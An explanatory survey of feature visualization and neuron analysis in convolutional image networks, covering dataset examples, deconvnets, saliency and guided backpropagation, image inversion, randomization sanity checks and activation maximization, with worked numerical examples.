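# Feature visualization and neuron analysis in convolutional networks

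## Convolutional networks and the question of what a unit detects

Feature visualization means making images that show what an internal part of an image-recognition network responds to. It is one of a wider set of methods, called neuron analysis, that examine a network one part at a time. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2013 and 2021 on convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of network for images. Engineers choose the layout of such a network, but its numerical settings, the weights, come from training on labelled photographs. Nobody decides in advance that a given part should respond to fur or to wheels, so researchers have to investigate what it responds to.

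### A filter on a small image

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products.

The chapter *Convolutions for Images* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* applies a filter to an image six pixels high and eight wide. The four middle columns are black, with the value 0, and the others are white, with the value 1. The filter is one pixel high and two wide, with weights 1 and −1, so its output is the left pixel minus the right one. Each row of the image reads 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1, and each row of the output reads 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0. The filter gives 1 where white turns to black, −1 where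 black turns to white, and 0 where neighbouring pixels match. If the image is turned on its side to make its edges horizontal, the output is 0 everywhere, so the filter detects only vertical edges.

The grid of outputs is the filter's feature map. Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), which turns every negative number into 0. The output row becomes 0 1 0 0 0 0 0, with a nonzero value only at the edge from white to black. Many networks also shrink their feature maps at intervals by pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small block. In *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) reduce a block containing 1, 1, 5 and 6 to a single 6. The result is the same wherever the 6 sits in the block, so pooling makes the network less sensitive to small shifts in the image.

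A real layer has many filters, and each produces its own feature map. The stacked maps are the channels of the layer's output, as red, green and blue are the channels of a colour image, and the next layer takes them as input. Each filter spans all the channels of its input, so a filter five pixels square on a colour image has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. Six such filters turn an image of 32 by 32 pixels into six maps of 28 by 28.

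Researchers commonly treat one channel as one unit, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel do in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Such a unit is one learned filter applied at every position, and its activation is the number it outputs at one position for one image. "Neuron" can refer to a whole channel or to a single position within a channel, depending on the paper.

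The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can affect it. In the first layer, this region is as large as the filter. Each further layer with filters K pixels wide adds K − 1 pixels to the width, so after L layers the width is 1 + L(K − 1). With filters three pixels wide, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 21 after ten. Pooling speeds up the growth because one step across a shrunken map spans several pixels of the image. Units in early layers can respond only to small patches, while units in late layers can respond to a whole face or car.

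### ImageNet, AlexNet and InceptionV1

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j, where z_k is the logit for class k. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class gets a probability of about 0.67. Raising its logit to 3 lifts the probability to 0.84, and so does lowering the other two logits by 1. To make images that show what a network has learned about a class, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking results by maximizing the logit rather than the probability. The usual explanation is that an image can reach a high probability by making the other classes unlikely, though they also considered it possible that softmax is harder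 to optimize through.

Most of the networks in this research were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million web photographs sorted by paid workers into roughly 22,000 categories. An annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Its main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses.

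*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet. It has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters. A single network had a top-5 error of 18.2%. The entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest averaged the predictions of seven networks and reached 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

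InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, won two years later. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network, which has 22 layers of weights but a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters. A single network using one crop per image had a top-5 error of 10.07%. Averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops per image reduced the error to 6.67%. The main part of InceptionV1 is a stack of nine modules. Each runs filters one, three and five pixels wide alongside a pooling step, then joins the results into one set of channels. The modules are numbered 3a to 5b, and later papers call them mixed3a to mixed5b. The first outputs 256 channels on a 28 by 28 grid, and the last outputs 1,024 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. Together the nine modules have 5,488 output channels.

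Zimmermann and colleagues point out that researchers tuned the details of feature visualization mainly to InceptionV1, so settings that work well there may not carry over to other networks.

### Differentiating with respect to the image

The training procedure measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels, a number called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Dive into Deep Learning demonstrates this with the two-pixel edge filter, starting from random weights and comparing the filter's output with the correct one. After ten rounds of adjustment, the weights are about 1.04 and −0.93, close to the true 1 and −1.

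In that calculation the image stays fixed and the weights vary. One can also fix the trained weights and use the same formula to calculate how an activation would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The edge filter's output is the left pixel minus the right pixel, so its derivative is 1 for the left pixel, −1 for the right pixel and 0 for every other pixel. Brightening the left pixel and darkening the right one therefore raises the output. In a deep network, the chain rule gives the derivative by working back through each layer to the pixels, and the software that trains the network can already do this.

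Most methods for studying units use this gradient in one of two ways. Some compute it once, on a photograph, to measure how sensitive an activation is to each pixel. Others use activation maximization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly computes the gradient, each time changing every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation. In both cases the gradient is local, so it describes the effect of very small changes to the current image and can be quite different for another one.

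### Why only the first layer can be read directly

Each of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters has 11 × 11 × 3 weights. Each weight multiplies the red, green or blue value of one pixel, so the filter can be displayed as an 11 × 11 colour picture. This picture also shows what excites the unit most, because among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one proportional to the filter gives the largest output.

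When Krizhevsky and colleagues printed the 96 filters, they saw coloured blobs, as well as stripes and edges of various widths and orientations. They had split the network across two graphics cards that exchanged data only at certain layers. In every training run, the filters on one card became largely insensitive to colour and those on the other largely specific to it. They had not designed this division, but could see it by looking at the weights.

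This approach already fails at the second layer. Each filter there has 5 × 5 × 48 weights, and each weight multiplies the output of a first-layer unit. A weight on a unit that detects diagonal stripes, for example, has no natural colour to be printed in. One could print the filter as 48 small grey grids, but to interpret them a reader would have to remember what all 48 first-layer units detect and allow for the ReLU and pooling steps in between. Weights in higher layers likewise describe a unit only in terms of units in the layer below. Zimmermann and colleagues left the very first convolutional layers out of their tests of how well people can predict what units respond to, because the filters in those layers can be inspected more directly.

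### The precedent in neuroscience

Physiologists had faced a similar problem with the brain, where they could not read the "weights" at all, so they presented stimuli and recorded how a cell responded. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) placed fine electrodes in the visual cortex of 24 lightly anaesthetized cats and shone spots and slits of light into their eyes. They recorded several hundred cells and studied 45 of them thoroughly, for two to nine hours each.

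One of those cells responded weakly to a small round spot at the centre of its receptive field, and not at all to a large spot covering the whole field. A narrow vertical slit of light excited it strongly, but a horizontal slit of the same size had no effect. Hubel and Wiesel explained these responses by mapping the field. Light in a central strip excited the cell, and light on either side inhibited it. A vertical slit fell entirely on the excitatory strip, while a horizontal slit or a large spot covered both kinds of region, so the effects cancelled. The edge filter with weights 1 and −1 gives 0 on a uniform patch for the same reason.

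Network researchers took the term "receptive field" from this tradition, along with the habit of characterizing a unit by the stimulus that activates it most. Hubel and Wiesel also guessed that cells responding to slits and edges feed into higher-order cells that need more complex stimuli, an idea that fits what researchers later saw in the layers of convolutional networks. Network researchers have a much easier task because they can record every unit at once, on a million images, and repeat any measurement exactly. They can also use the gradient to find effective stimuli, whereas Hubel and Wiesel had to change the size, shape and orientation of a light until the cell fired.

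The cat experiments showed what made a cell fire but not what the rest of the brain did with the signal, and the network methods have the same limitation. Hubel and Wiesel could only suggest, for instance, that these cells might play a part in the perception of movement.

### Three questions about a unit

The question "What does this unit detect?" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from using evidence about one meaning to answer another.

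To find out what excites a unit in general, researchers can search a large dataset for the images that activate it most strongly (dataset examples), synthesize an image that activates it strongly (activation maximization), or check whether its feature maps line up with regions that people have labelled "dog" or "striped" (network dissection). Each method can mislead in a different way. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives the example of a channel whose most strongly activating images all show a dog with a tennis ball. The channel might respond to the dog, the ball or both, and more photographs of the same kind would not settle which.

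Attribution methods assign each part of a particular input a share in a unit's response. They include deconvnets, which project an activation back through the layers to the pixels, and gradient maps. For a photograph of a dog and a ball, attribution may point to the ball. This does not necessarily make the unit a ball detector, since it might respond to something else in the next photograph. Olah and colleagues note that some older papers call attribution "feature visualization".

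Finding out what a network uses a unit for requires looking at the layers after it. *Learned Features* gives the hypothetical example of a "husky" unit that draws on earlier units for snouts, fluffy fur and snow. Knowing only that one of those earlier units responds to snow would not reveal that the network treats snow as evidence of a husky. Researchers can set the unit's output to zero and see what the network then gets wrong (ablation), or follow the weights that lead out of the unit, as in the study of circuits. They can also extend attribution from the unit to the final classes. In an example from Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), detecting a floppy ear raises the probability the network assigns to "labrador retriever".

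### The line of development, 2009 to 2021

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization in 2009, before large convolutional networks were widely used. AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet competition gave researchers a network worth studying, and in 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used deconvnets to trace activations in similar networks back to the input pixels. In 2015 several groups found constraints that made synthesized images easier to interpret, and Google engineers published DeepDream, which amplifies whatever patterns a network detects in a photograph. A year later Anh Nguyen and colleagues obtained far more realistic images by using a second network to generate them.

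In 2017, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues analyzed units quantitatively with network dissection, while Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert refined the synthesized images in the online journal Distill. In 2018, another Distill essay combined feature visualization with attribution, and Google released Lucid, a library for making such images. The Distill essays on circuits began in 2020. Around the same time, Judy Borowski and colleagues ran the first careful tests of whether the images help people predict what a unit does. According to the summary by Zimmermann and colleagues, the images do help, but no more than photographs that strongly activate the unit. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, according to Li and colleagues, and transformers, a design that came from language processing, took over in 2021.

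## Starting from real images: strongest examples, deconvolution and gradients

The simplest way to find out what activates a unit is to collect its dataset examples. Researchers rank a large set of photographs by the unit's activation, keep the top few, and crop each to the receptive field of its strongest activation. These patches often immediately suggest a description, such as "dog faces" or "printed text".

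### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used this procedure to test whether a network learns to detect objects that nobody has labelled. They trained a network with AlexNet's architecture on Places, 2.4 million photographs sorted into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. These labels name the scene but not the objects in it. For comparison, they used a network with the same architecture trained on ImageNet, whose labels name objects.

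For each unit they ranked about 200,000 images, roughly half of them scenes and half objects. They expected the receptive field calculated from the network's layout to be larger than the region that affected the unit's activation, so they measured that region directly. They covered part of each top-ranked image with a random patch 11 pixels square, moved the patch in steps of three pixels to make about 5,000 covered copies, and recorded how much the activation changed for each copy. Averaging the changes over a unit's top images gave its empirical receptive field. This was about 18 pixels wide in the first pooling layer, close to the theoretical 19. In the last pooling layer, pool5, it averaged 72 pixels, compared with a theoretical 195.

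Paid workers then looked at the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, cropped to the region that activated it. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. Colours and simple elements were common themes in the early layers, and objects were common in the late ones. In pool5 of the scene network, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people, and six each detected a different type of lamp. The scene network had more object detectors than the ImageNet network, although its labels did not name objects.

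The object detectors that emerge in training seem to follow an object's usefulness for the task more than its frequency. Zhou and colleagues measured both on 8,220 scene photographs in which people had outlined and named every object. The number of pool5 units for an object had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of scene types for which that object was the most informative clue, but only 0.54 with how often the object appeared.

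A separate experiment supports this. The researchers deleted outlined objects from a photograph one at a time, each time choosing the object whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, and stopped when the network misclassified the scene. The bed was among the last objects left in 87% of bedrooms, and the bookcase in 96% of bookstores. But 115 of the 256 units in pool5 did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether these units had learned textures or parts, or had not finished learning.

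### What the strongest examples leave open

Dataset examples cannot separate what excites a unit from what merely accompanies it, as with the dog and the tennis ball earlier. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives a real case from the fifth layer of a network much like AlexNet. The nine patches that most excited one unit seemed to have little in common, because viewers naturally compare the objects in the foreground. Further analysis suggested that the unit was responding to the grass behind them.

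The examples also cannot show that a unit prefers something if none of the photographs in the collection contain it. Looking only at the top of the ranking limits them further. The workers saw 60 images for each unit, or 0.03% of the 200,000, so a unit labeled "lamp" from those images might still respond moderately to many other things.

### The deconvnet, step by step

Zeiler and Fergus reached their conclusion about the grass with a deconvnet, which is meant to show the structure within a patch that caused an activation. It is the network run in reverse, with the same filters and no training of its own. The procedure is as follows:

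1. Run a photograph through the network. In every block that max pooling reduces to one number, record which position held the largest value. These records are called switches.
2. Choose one activation in the layer under study and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool. Put each value back in the position that the switch recorded and fill the rest of the block with zeros. If the 6 in a block of 1, 1, 5 and 6 was at the top right, the returning value goes to the top right.
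4. Apply the ReLU to the returning values, so that negative ones become 0. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that the network's own feature maps are never negative, so a reconstruction of them should not be either.
5. Apply the transposed filters. Each value places a copy of its filter, multiplied by that value, on the layer below, and overlapping copies add up. With the two-pixel edge filter (1, −1), a returning value of 3 adds 3 to the left pixel and −3 to the right one.
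6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the pixels are reached, leaving out the unpooling where a layer has none.

The result looks like a fragment of the photograph in which some structures stand out and others are faint. Zeiler and Fergus made these pictures for the nine strongest activations of each unit they examined and showed them beside the corresponding image patches.

The pictures for layer 2 showed corners and other combinations of edges and colours, and those for layer 3 showed textures, such as mesh patterns and text. Layer 4 units were closer to particular classes, such as dog faces for one unit and birds' legs for another. Layer 5 showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in many poses. During training, the pictures for the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while those for the upper layers took 40 to 50.

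### Repairing AlexNet's first layers

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to revise AlexNet's design. They found that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that arise when a grid samples an image too sparsely. They traced the aliasing to the first layer's stride, the distance the filter moves between positions, and reduced it from four pixels to two. They also shrank the filters from 11 pixels square to 7.

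Their copy of AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.1% on the validation images, and the revised network had 16.5%. Averaging six networks gave a top-5 error of 14.8% on the test images, which they reported as the best published result on that dataset.

This is good evidence that looking inside a network can help to improve it, though the deconvnet was only partly responsible. Printing the first-layer filters was enough to reveal the gap in the middle frequencies, and that doesn't require a deconvnet. The revised network also had full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had left some out because it was split between two graphics cards. The published comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

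### Covering parts of the image

A deconvnet picture suggests which part of a photograph matters, and covering that part tests this directly. Zeiler and Fergus chose the layer-5 unit that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They then slid a grey square across the photograph and, at each position, recorded the unit's total activation and the probability the network gave to the correct class.

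In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, this unit's deconvnet picture showed the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the unit's activity and the probability of "pomeranian" both fell. If the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

In two other photographs, the strongest unit responded to a different part of the image from the one the classifier relied on. In a picture of a car, the strongest unit responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture of several people and a dog, the strongest unit responded to the faces, while the correct answer depended on the dog.

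Zeiler and Fergus took the fall in activity to confirm that their deconvnet pictures were genuine. This supports the pictures they tested, but they showed results for only three photographs. The test is useful mainly because it changes the input and measures the result, which requires no theory of how to run a network backwards.

### Three methods that differ at one step

The gradient gives a related measurement in a single backward pass, which is faster than processing thousands of covered copies, but it only describes the effect of very small changes to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the gradient to draw saliency maps, which show how sensitive a class score is to each pixel of a photograph. Each pixel's brightness in the map is the largest absolute value of the gradient among the red, green and blue channels. The paper also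 synthesized images of whole classes.

To check that the saliency maps highlighted the right parts of an image, Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. They treated the most salient pixels as samples of the object and the least salient as samples of the background, then used an existing colour-based method to complete the outline. Their top-5 localization error was 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but it was trained on boxes drawn around objects, while the saliency method was trained only on class labels.

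They also showed that the deconvnet is almost the same calculation as the gradient. Both use the same transposed filter to go back through a convolution. At a pooling step, only the largest value in a block affects the output, so the gradient goes to the position that the deconvnet's switch records. The methods differ only at the ReLU. The gradient calculation passes the signal back where the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. The deconvnet instead passes the signal back where the signal itself is positive.

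In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two conditions and called the result guided backpropagation. The table shows all three rules applied to the same four positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input to the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal returning from above | 1 | 4 | −5 | −3 |
| Output with the gradient | 1 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
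| Output with the deconvnet | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At position 2 the ReLU was off, so a slight change in its input would have changed nothing, and the gradient is correctly 0. The deconvnet still passes on the 4. At position 3 the ReLU was on, and raising its input would have lowered the activation under study. The gradient keeps this negative influence, while the other two methods discard it. Of the three methods, only the gradient gives a true derivative of something the network computes.

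At every layer, guided backpropagation passes the signal back only through units that are active and have positive derivatives. A pixel therefore stands out only if a path of such units connects it to the output, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains. Most pixels have no such path, so the result is clean lines on an empty background.

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new method because their network had no max pooling, and therefore no switches. Without switches, the deconvnet gave usable pictures of the first three layers but no recognizable structure higher up. They explained that units in high layers respond to many different arrangements, so a single pattern can represent such a unit only when it is based on a particular photograph. Their method, guided backpropagation, gave sharp pictures with or without switches, and its pictures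 were cleaner than the deconvnet's even in networks with max pooling. At the time, researchers saw this sharpness as an advantage.

### Rebuilding an image from a whole layer

Inversion starts from all the activations in a layer and asks how much of the photograph they preserve. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded a layer's activations for a photograph, started again from random noise, and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the new image produced nearly the same activations. If Φ(x) stands for the layer's activations on image x, and x₀ is the photograph, the quantity to minimize is

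‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + R(x).

The first term measures the mismatch in activations. R is a regularizer with two parts, one that keeps pixel values within a normal range and one that penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. The method uses no switches or other records from the layers in between, so anything specific to the photograph must come from the chosen layer.

In a close copy of AlexNet, reconstructions from all the convolutional layers were recognizable versions of the photograph that became fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers rearranged similar parts. An image of a flamingo, for example, turned into several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. These images produced almost the same activations in the late layers as the original did. At the last layer, the difference was only 8.5% of the typical distance between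 the activations of two different photographs.

When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the regularizer, the match improved to 5.3%, but the images no longer looked much like photographs. A good match in activations therefore does not guarantee a natural-looking image, and some of the natural appearance came from the regularizer.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a second network for each layer, trained on ImageNet to predict the photograph from the layer's activations. Training minimizes squared pixel error, so the ideal output is the average of all natural images that could have produced those activations. This average keeps the details that the layer preserves sharp and blurs those that vary among the images. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) explains that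 this averaging makes the results look over-smoothed.

The blurry images preserved colour and the rough position of objects even from AlexNet's last layer, whereas the sharper images from Mahendran and Vedaldi had lost them. This may be because their search accepts any image whose activations match approximately, while a trained network can learn to use small differences between activations.

However, a trained inversion network can also fill in colours that its input doesn't contain. Given only descriptions of edges computed from greyscale photographs, similar networks coloured grass and sky correctly because they had learned what colour such things usually are. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested AlexNet by changing a red apple to green and to blue, and could recover the colour precisely from the last layer. Training on ordinary apples would not have led the inversion network to produce blue, so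 the result helps to rule out this explanation for AlexNet.

They then removed the five largest activations in the last layer, which determine the network's best guesses, and the reconstruction barely got worse. It was much worse when they kept only those five, so most of the information about the image lay in the small scores for the other classes. In the first fully connected layer, setting every non-zero activation to the same value also hardly changed the reconstruction, so which units were active mattered far more than how strongly they were active.

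Inversion shows that late layers retain more than the identity of the object. It does not show what any single unit responds to, and information that a second network can extract from a layer may have little effect on the first network's decisions.

### Pictures that hardly depend on the unit

Deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures are meant to represent a single unit. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether they do. They pointed out that the backward pass has two inputs, the choice of activation and the information stored on the forward pass, all of which comes from the photograph. This stored information consists of the pooling switches and, for the gradient and guided backpropagation, the record of which ReLUs were on.

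They kept the stored information from one photograph fixed and started the backward pass from the most active neuron, then from a random one, and then from a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially in the deepest layers. They concluded that the pictures depend mainly on the stored information and are poor descriptions of individual neurons.

Deconvnet pictures had seemed so specific mostly because researchers normally applied the method to photographs they had already chosen for exciting the unit strongly. The picture for a dog-face unit showed a dog's face because the photograph contained one.

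In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained how this happens by analyzing untrained networks with random weights. A patch of two pixels with values 1 and 0 illustrates the core of the argument. A random filter (a, b) gives the output a × 1 + b × 0 = a, so it is active only when a is positive. Among the active filters, b is negative as often as it is positive. When many active filters are added together, the b's cancel and the a's accumulate, leaving a multiple of the original patch, (1, 0).

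Guided backpropagation in effect computes this sum. It returns only the active filters and gives them all positive multipliers, because it discards negative signals. The plain gradient uses positive and negative multipliers equally, so the a's cancel as well and only noise remains. A deconvnet without pooling returns both active and inactive filters, which also gives noise. With max pooling, the switches nearly always point to active positions, so the deconvnet starts to recover the photograph too.

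Nie and colleagues thank a reader for finding an error in the proof of their main theorem, so their experiments matter more than the formal result. The experimental results match their argument. In a random network with one convolutional layer of 256 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognizable image of a tabby cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. Adding max pooling made the cat appear in the deconvnet image too.

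In a trained network the recovery is only partial. In VGG-16, a 2014 classifier with 16 layers of weights, the trained convolutional layers filtered out some parts of the photograph, such as the background, but the same parts disappeared whichever class score the researchers started from. Randomizing the last layers barely changed the guided backpropagation pictures. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

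The two studies disagree about the plain gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw little change in it when they switched neurons, but Nie and colleagues measured large average changes between classes over 10,000 images. Both could be right if the bright region stays on the main object while the fine speckle within it changes. A viewer would then see little difference, but a pixel-by-pixel distance would pick up the change in the speckle.

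### Randomization tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of comparison into two general tests. In the first, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working down, and redrew the map after each replacement. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change as that learning is erased.

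They ran the test on Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, and on smaller networks. Randomizing the network changed the gradient maps and those from GradCAM, a method that draws a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, however much of the network they randomized. A simple edge detector, which uses neither a trained network nor any data, produced strikingly similar pictures.

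In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Yet on a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still gave most of the digit positive relevance, as though the network had learned what a 0 looks like.

Some methods fell between these results. Several of them multiply the gradient by the pixel values. When a digit lies on a black background, where the pixel values are zero, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, so the map traces the digit even if the gradient is meaningless. In the weight test, the signed values in these maps lost their correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps. Adebayo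 and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues applied the tests to class predictions, so the results bear less directly on units in the middle of a network. The finding that guided backpropagation ignores the weights also doesn't hold in every case. When Nie and colleagues randomized only the first layer of VGG-16, the pictures from guided backpropagation became blurry, so the early weights do matter.

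*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds the objection that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. Its test images contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object the network had to name, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network. This version of the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

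That result weakens the claim that guided backpropagation merely copies its input, but it is consistent with the theory of partial recovery. The two networks had different convolutional weights, and each could have learned to filter out the object that was irrelevant to its task. It is harder to show how one unit differs from its neighbours within a single network. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this, and the pictures hardly changed from unit to unit.

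### What remains usable

The plain gradient has held up best of the three backward methods, though its maps are noisy and describe only the effects of small changes. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the weights changed the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified. Researchers still use this test on new designs, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did with a transformer's saliency maps. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still mislead.

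Guided backpropagation also remained in use, and for some purposes its weakness does little harm. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that both the gradient and their own version of guided backpropagation pick out the main object in a photograph, whatever its class. Combined with a standard outlining method, the resulting maps separated objects from their backgrounds nearly as well as the best methods of the time.

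A deconvnet picture used to describe a unit is best treated as a hypothesis to test. If the grass unit really responds to grass, for example, covering the grass should lower its activation and covering the objects in front should not. The criticism does not apply to dataset examples, because ranking photographs by activation involves no backward pass. In later tests, these examples helped people predict a unit's responses.

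Ranking and covering are both limited to the photographs in the collection, but activation maximization can go beyond them. Mahendran and Vedaldi noted that it also avoids the problem they had found in deconvnets. It starts from random noise, so the picture can't come from a photograph's switches and ReLU records.

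## Synthesizing an image that excites a unit

Activation maximization works as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the activation, a(x), where x stands for all the pixel values.
3. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction of its gradient: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
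5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of steps or when the activation barely rises any more.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) still use this rule in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, running 1,000 steps per image on three convolutional networks and a transformer.

Most versions also include a regularizer R, weighted by a number λ. The goal is then

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)],

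where argmax means the image x that makes the bracket as large as possible.

A unit with only two input pixels, weighted 3 and 4, shows why the search needs a constraint. Its activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂, so doubling the pixel values doubles the activation, and no image maximizes it. Let R be the squared length of x, x₁² + x₂², and let λ be 0.5. The gradient of the activation minus λR is then (3 − x₁, 4 − x₂), which is zero only at x = (3, 4), where the activation is 9 + 16 = 25. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5, the search passes through (1.5, 2), (2.25, 3) and (2.625, 3.5), halving the remaining distance at each step.

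With λ = 1, the optimum would be (1.5, 2), the same pattern at half the contrast. For a linear unit, this penalty affects only the contrast, and the pattern is always the filter itself. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image. There may be many local peaks, and both the starting image and the regularizer can affect which pattern appears.

### The first experiments

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Their networks had three hidden layers, were not convolutional, and learned from unlabeled images. One dataset contained 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels), and the other contained 100,000 patches of natural images (12 × 12 pixels). Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average length of the training images, instead of subtracting a penalty. In the two-pixel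 example, fixing the length at 5 would again give (3, 4).

They started the search from nine different noise images for each unit. Most searches ended at roughly the same pattern and nearly the same activation. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could have had many separate peaks. They also fed each finished pattern to the other units in the layer and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for. Deconvnet pictures, by contrast, hardly change from one unit to the next.

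Some third-layer patterns from the digit networks looked like distorted digits, and those from the natural patches included corners. The images also showed that one network's second-layer units responded to clean edges and gratings, although its first-layer filters looked so poor that the researchers might otherwise have dismissed it as a bad model of natural images.

With patches 20 pixels square, the searches no longer all led to the same pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because digits and tiny patches are simple images, though they expected convolutional networks to handle larger images better.

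### Images of ImageNet classes

Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network much like AlexNet. For each class c they maximized S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where S_c(I) is the class's logit for image I and the second term again penalizes the image's squared length. They had subtracted the average training image from all the network's inputs, so they started from an image of zeros and added the average back at the end.

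Choosing a unit was easy in a network trained with labels, because each class had its own logit. Earlier, with a network trained without labels, researchers had needed a separate set of labelled images to find out which unit corresponded to a class.

The resulting images combined several aspects of a class. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) describe recognizable dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, and note that parts such as the ears were repeated across the image. The images did not look like photographs of these things. They showed which parts raised the logit, but gave little sign that the network required those parts to be arranged correctly.

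### Choosing what to maximize

The same procedure works for any quantity that has a gradient. *Feature Visualization* lists the common choices, and most of its images use the second one in the table.

| Target | Quantity to maximize | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| One position of a unit | The activation at that position | Only pixels in its receptive field change |
| A whole unit | The activations across its feature map | The pattern can appear anywhere and may repeat |
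| A whole layer | The squares of all its activations | Whatever the layer already responds to gets stronger, as in DeepDream |
| A class logit | The raw score for the class | Evidence for the class accumulates |
| A class probability | The softmax output for the class | Evidence for other classes may also disappear |

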